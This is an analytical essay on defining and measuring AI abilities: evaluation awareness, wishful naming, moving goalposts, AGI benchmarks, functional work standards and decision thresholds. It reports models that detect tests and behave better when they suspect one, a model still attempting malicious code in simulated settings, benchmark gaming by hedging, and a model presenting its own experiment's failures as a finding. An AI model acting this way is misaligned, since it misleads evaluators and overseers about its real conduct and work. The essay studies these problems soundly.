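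OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, since a simulator was producing them. It still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. So a model can recognise that its surroundings are artificial without concluding that anyone is judging its conduct. A model that thinks nobody real is involved may behave worse than it would in real use, while one that thinks it is being graded may behave better. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" can hide this difference.

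### Definition, evidence and date

The review and the later reports conflict partly because they define situational awareness differently. Uuk and colleagues require positive studies to show introspection, which isn't necessary for evaluation awareness. Passing the DeepMind tests requires enough awareness to be dangerous, while most system cards report only whether the model noticed a test. A model could easily fail the DeepMind tests and still interrupt a tester to say that it is being tested.

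Other disagreements are about evidence, and better experiments could settle them. They include how much of Gemini's score of 0.83 came from memory, how often models classify an interaction as a test when it isn't one, and why the newer Claude models behaved so well in AISI's exercises.

The age of the models may explain more of the conflict than either. The review includes none of the models from the 2026 reports. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 identified more than three times the share of tests that Opus 4.5, the previous release, did. Conclusions about models from mid-2025 are therefore a poor guide to models from late 2026. Running the eleven DeepMind tests on current models would show how much of the conflict is due to age.

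If we read Laine's definition as a set of abilities, the leading models of late 2026 are situationally aware, though unevenly. They can identify themselves as AI models, and some often detect that they are being tested and change their behavior. But models of this kind can also get the year wrong and mistake their own output for someone else's.

### Do memorised cues matter if behaviour changes anyway?

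Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests, and wrongly suspects a test in a share $f$ of real cases. It misbehaves at a rate $b_s$ when it suspects a test and $b_u$ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between tests and real use, its misbehaviour in real use exceeds its misbehaviour in tests by

$$(r - f)(b_u - b_s).$$

With $r$ at 40%, $f$ at 10%, $b_u$ at 10% and $b_s$ at 2%, the model misbehaves in 6.8% of tests and 9.2% of real cases, a gap of 2.4 points. The formula doesn't depend on how the model recognises tests. If it has memorised a benchmark and behaves better whenever it sees one of the questions, the results are just as misleading as if it had worked out the testers' purpose by reasoning.

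The formula also shows that recognising a test creates no gap if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects one, because $b_u - b_s$ is then zero. The evidence on the size of this difference is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which changing a model's awareness of tests shifted its safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. They also cite a study in which adding or removing statements of that awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

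Whether a model recognises tests from memory or from general signs affects how useful new tests will be. If it relies only on memory, $r$ should fall sharply on new tests, and people can take the results more or less at face value. If it relies on general signs, such as a scenario that is too neat or a temptation that is too convenient, new tests that share those signs won't help much. Uuk and colleagues are therefore right to ask whether models had seen the benchmarks before. But the answer mainly helps show how widely models can recognise tests. If a model behaves well only on tests it remembers, those tests are still unreliable.

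## What harm is done by definitions that ask too little or too much?

If a definition of understanding requires too little, people may trust a model too much. A pharmacist who hears that a model "understands" drug interactions, for example, may stop checking its advice. An official who has read the same test results, but uses a definition that requires too much, may hear that the model "doesn't really understand anything" and see no need to ask how it could help a poisoner.

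### Wishful names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) accused fellow AI researchers of using "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. He warned that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding, advice quoted in the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

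Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples. Some programs recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames the second label G1073, such a program works exactly as before, but it no longer looks as if it knows anything about minds.

Ireson-Paine, summarising the paper, adds that such programs will never imitate abilities like understanding language, certainly not in the way people have them. That doesn't follow, because a bad name is no evidence of what a program can do. Language models also pass McDermott's test easily, because their weights are already unlabelled numbers and a model renamed G0034 would still translate French.

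Today people give wishful names to benchmarks and to the text that models write. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling a model's intermediate text "thinking" or a "reasoning trace". They cite the experiments in which nonsensical steps did not harm the answers, and a study in which users had to decide whether to accept a model's answer without being able to check it. Users who also saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept the answer, including when it was wrong.

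This is a real danger, but the name may not be the cause, since a fluent argument can persuade people under any heading. The study compared people who saw the text with people who didn't, so it can't show whether a heading such as "scratch work" would have made anyone more careful.

Kambhampati and colleagues give a better example of a misleading name. Some developers treat the length of a model's intermediate text as a measure of how hard it is thinking. Kambhampati's group trained a transformer to solve complicated mazes, using records of a standard search method, and then gave it grids with no walls. It failed on these trivial problems and often wrote until it ran out of space. Anyone who had credited it with "planning a route" after seeing it solve the mazes would have expected it to succeed, since a person who can solve a hard maze can also cross an empty grid. The model was small and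 trained only on mazes, so the result is weak evidence of how commercial models would do. Still, it shows how a word borrowed from people can lead us to trust a model in untested cases.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that users should ignore the intermediate text and check the answer. They would also let developers stop making the text readable. They report that the accuracy of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell when it was trained to write its intermediate text in tidier English. I would be slower to give up readable text, because it may leave out most of a model's reasons and still help people monitor what the model is doing. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have asked developers to preserve it for that purpose.

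### "Stochastic parrots" as a public message

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without regard to their meaning. Kempt and Lavie think this comparison suited early models but now does harm. They argue that it confuses a difference in kind with a difference in ability, since a model's speech may be fundamentally unlike ours without being worse. The comparison may also lead the public to underestimate what models can do, take fewer precautions when using them, and see little need to regulate them.

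Lin explains that the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of the size of models, the sources of their data and the harm that human-like text can do. The claim about meaning was only one part of that critique. When people repeat that claim alone, they can seem to be saying that the systems are too weak to worry about, although the critique was a warning about powerful systems.

Kempt and Lavie offer no survey showing that the phrase has had this effect, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Lin cites nationally representative studies in which people came to see AI as more human-like over time. But someone can find a chatbot human-like without knowing that it can write an attack on a computer network.

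The effect on institutions is easier to see. Lin collected academic publishers' AI policies as of 1 April 2026. Two, from SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, described language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The next month, a model solved the unit distance problem. An editor who reads the policy to decide whether a model could have written a submission, or could find the mistake in one, needs to know which tasks models can do, even if the publishers answer that solving the problem wasn't creative in the human way. Lin recommends naming the tasks and reporting how reliably a particular system performs them.

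Someone can also believe that models grasp no meaning and still worry a great deal about them. A computer worm can lock a hospital's records without understanding what a hospital is. People go wrong when they treat "it doesn't understand" as a prediction about what a system can do, because it is one only under some definitions.

### Fair and unfair changes of standard

People often accuse AI's critics of saying, whenever a machine does something that supposedly required intelligence, that it didn't require intelligence after all. Sometimes the critics are right. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter's guess was a factual claim about what chess requires, and it was false, so people had good reason to stop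 treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

Such a change is fair when we can state the flaw in the old test without mentioning that a machine has passed it. The company Mercor revised a benchmark of professional work for this kind of reason. Mercor (2026) reports that in July 2026 it discovered models were raising their scores by hedging aggressively, which it calls "scattergunning". The new version no longer rewards noncommittal answers. A client who asked a lawyer which of two contracts to sign would be just as unhappy with an answer that covered both, so the change holds models to a standard that already applied to people.

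An unfair change has no such reason. Suppose a critic says that a system can't reason until it proves a theorem nobody has proved before. A system does so, and the critic replies that real reasoning takes something more, but can't name a task that would reveal the missing part or explain why human mathematicians have it. The critic may still be right that something is missing. But the system's success should have raised the critic's estimate of it, and that can never happen if the critic changes the standard after every success.

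Some changes to a measure are fair for one purpose and misleading for another. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised its overall index of models twice in about a week. It dropped a test that the best models had nearly maxed out, added harder ones and raised the share of hidden questions from 20% to 45%. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 and GPT-6 Astra's from 61 to 53, although the models hadn't changed. The revisions make sense for choosing between models, because hidden questions are harder to memorise and a test that every model passes can't rank them. But a reader who compared scores across versions would think the models had got worse.

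### What counts as general intelligence?

Arguments about moving goalposts are most common over artificial general intelligence (AGI). In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined AGI by what a system can do, whatever process it uses and whether or not it is conscious. They grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging", one level below competent.

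François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two programs learn to play a new board game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Efficiency passes the prediction test, because we should expect the quick learner to do better at the next unfamiliar game. Whether it matters depends on the decision. How a system learned matters to a firm whose products change every month, but not to one that just wants its contracts translated. The two definitions also overlap, because Morris and colleagues count learning new tasks among the abilities a general system needs.

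The ARC Prize Foundation follows its co-founder Chollet in defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It tests for this with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts players into simple games without telling them the rules or the goal. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

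Astra got that score in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, which kept only the notes it chose to write down, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions. But the human players kept their memories between moves, so by the parity test the higher score is the fairer comparison.

The foundation had also predicted that models would keep needing more moves than people, even when they won. For the human comparison, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. In one run with the hidden reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and the foundation reports that its prediction failed.

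It doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, though, and this is a fair use of its standard, because it said at the launch that a full score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Chollet's own definition gives a further reason for caution. Counting moves measures a player's experience inside the game but not what the player learned beforehand, and Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. People bring years of experience too, and nobody has a good way to put the two kinds of experience on one scale. Critics who rely on this point should say how they would measure prior experience, because otherwise no result could count in a model's favour.

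### Functional standards can be severe

A functional definition can be strict, although people sometimes assume that a system can meet one just by sounding clever. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and its staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

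*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which work by the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. That doesn't mean they can do 65% of the job, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one piece, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A sceptic might say that Astra didn't understand its own experiment, and could cite this specific error as evidence.

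The human comparison is less exact than it seems, because colleagues also send back each other's drafts. Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time and Epoch partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense for finding out what models still can't do. But if Epoch kept dropping tasks as models mastered them, it would keep reporting that "none met our standard" until no tasks were left.

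Keeping the tasks fixed gives a clearer view of progress. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 paid freelance jobs, such as designing a logo or modelling a house, and professionals judge whether a model's work is as good as the freelancer's. Jones's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025) reported that the best system completed 2.5% of them in October 2025. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reported that the figure was 41.3% by November 2026.

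Functional standards are harder to set when there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Because nobody can check the right answers, they looked for cases where experienced researchers agree, as Anthropic explains. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better.

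Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the rest did worse. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from a guesser. These results are from the summer of 2026, when models were settling open questions in mathematics.

The parity test makes the result look slightly less damning. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so a single expert might also have scored near chance on the full set of proposals. Baig and colleagues also found obstacles that had little to do with judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that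 had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. A reader of the *TASTE* summary on the forum LessWrong objected that both sides had too little to work with, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the models couldn't search the web. That seems a fair complaint about the evidence, and a longer test could address it.

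### How sure does one need to be?

Evidence like this seldom settles whether a system has an ability. People have to act anyway, and how sure they need to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the system has the ability, $C_{\text{credit}}$ the cost of wrongly crediting it and $C_{\text{deny}}$ the cost of wrongly denying it. Acting as if the system has the ability has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{credit}}$, and acting as if it doesn't has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{deny}}$. The first is lower when

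$$p > \frac{C_{\text{credit}}}{C_{\text{credit}} + C_{\text{deny}}}.$$

Suppose the ability is finding at least half of the serious security flaws in unfamiliar code, without help. A software company wonders whether to let a model replace its human reviewers. A government risk assessor wonders whether to restrict access to the same model, in case criminals use it. They agree on the definition, and the invented costs are as follows:

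| Who decides | Cost of wrongly crediting the ability | Cost of wrongly denying it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $900,000, from flaws that slip through | $100,000, for reviewers it didn't need | 90% |
| Risk assessor | $1 million, from delaying a harmless product | $19 million, from attacks | 5% |

Suppose the evidence puts the probability at 40%. Relying on the model would cost the company an expected $540,000, compared with $40,000 for keeping its reviewers. Restricting the model has an expected cost of $600,000, compared with $7.6 million for leaving it open. So the company should act as if the model lacks the ability and the assessor should act as if it has it, even though they agree on all the facts.

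The assessor's costs are guesses. But if attacks did only half as much damage, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 10%, still far below 40%.

A definition does harm when people build their own threshold of confidence into it. The company's engineers might say "it can't really find flaws" when they mean that they aren't 90% sure it can. If the assessor takes them at their word, she will leave the model open. Similarly, a review that finds it "weakly implausible" that models are situationally aware shouldn't reassure someone whose threshold is 5%.

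The company and the assessor sometimes need different definitions. The company needs a model that finds flaws reliably, while a criminal may need to find only one. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts is no use as a reviewer, but a criminal who can make 100 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, chance of succeeding at least once. The assessor should then ask what the model can do in 100 attempts, and state that this differs from the ability the company was asking about.
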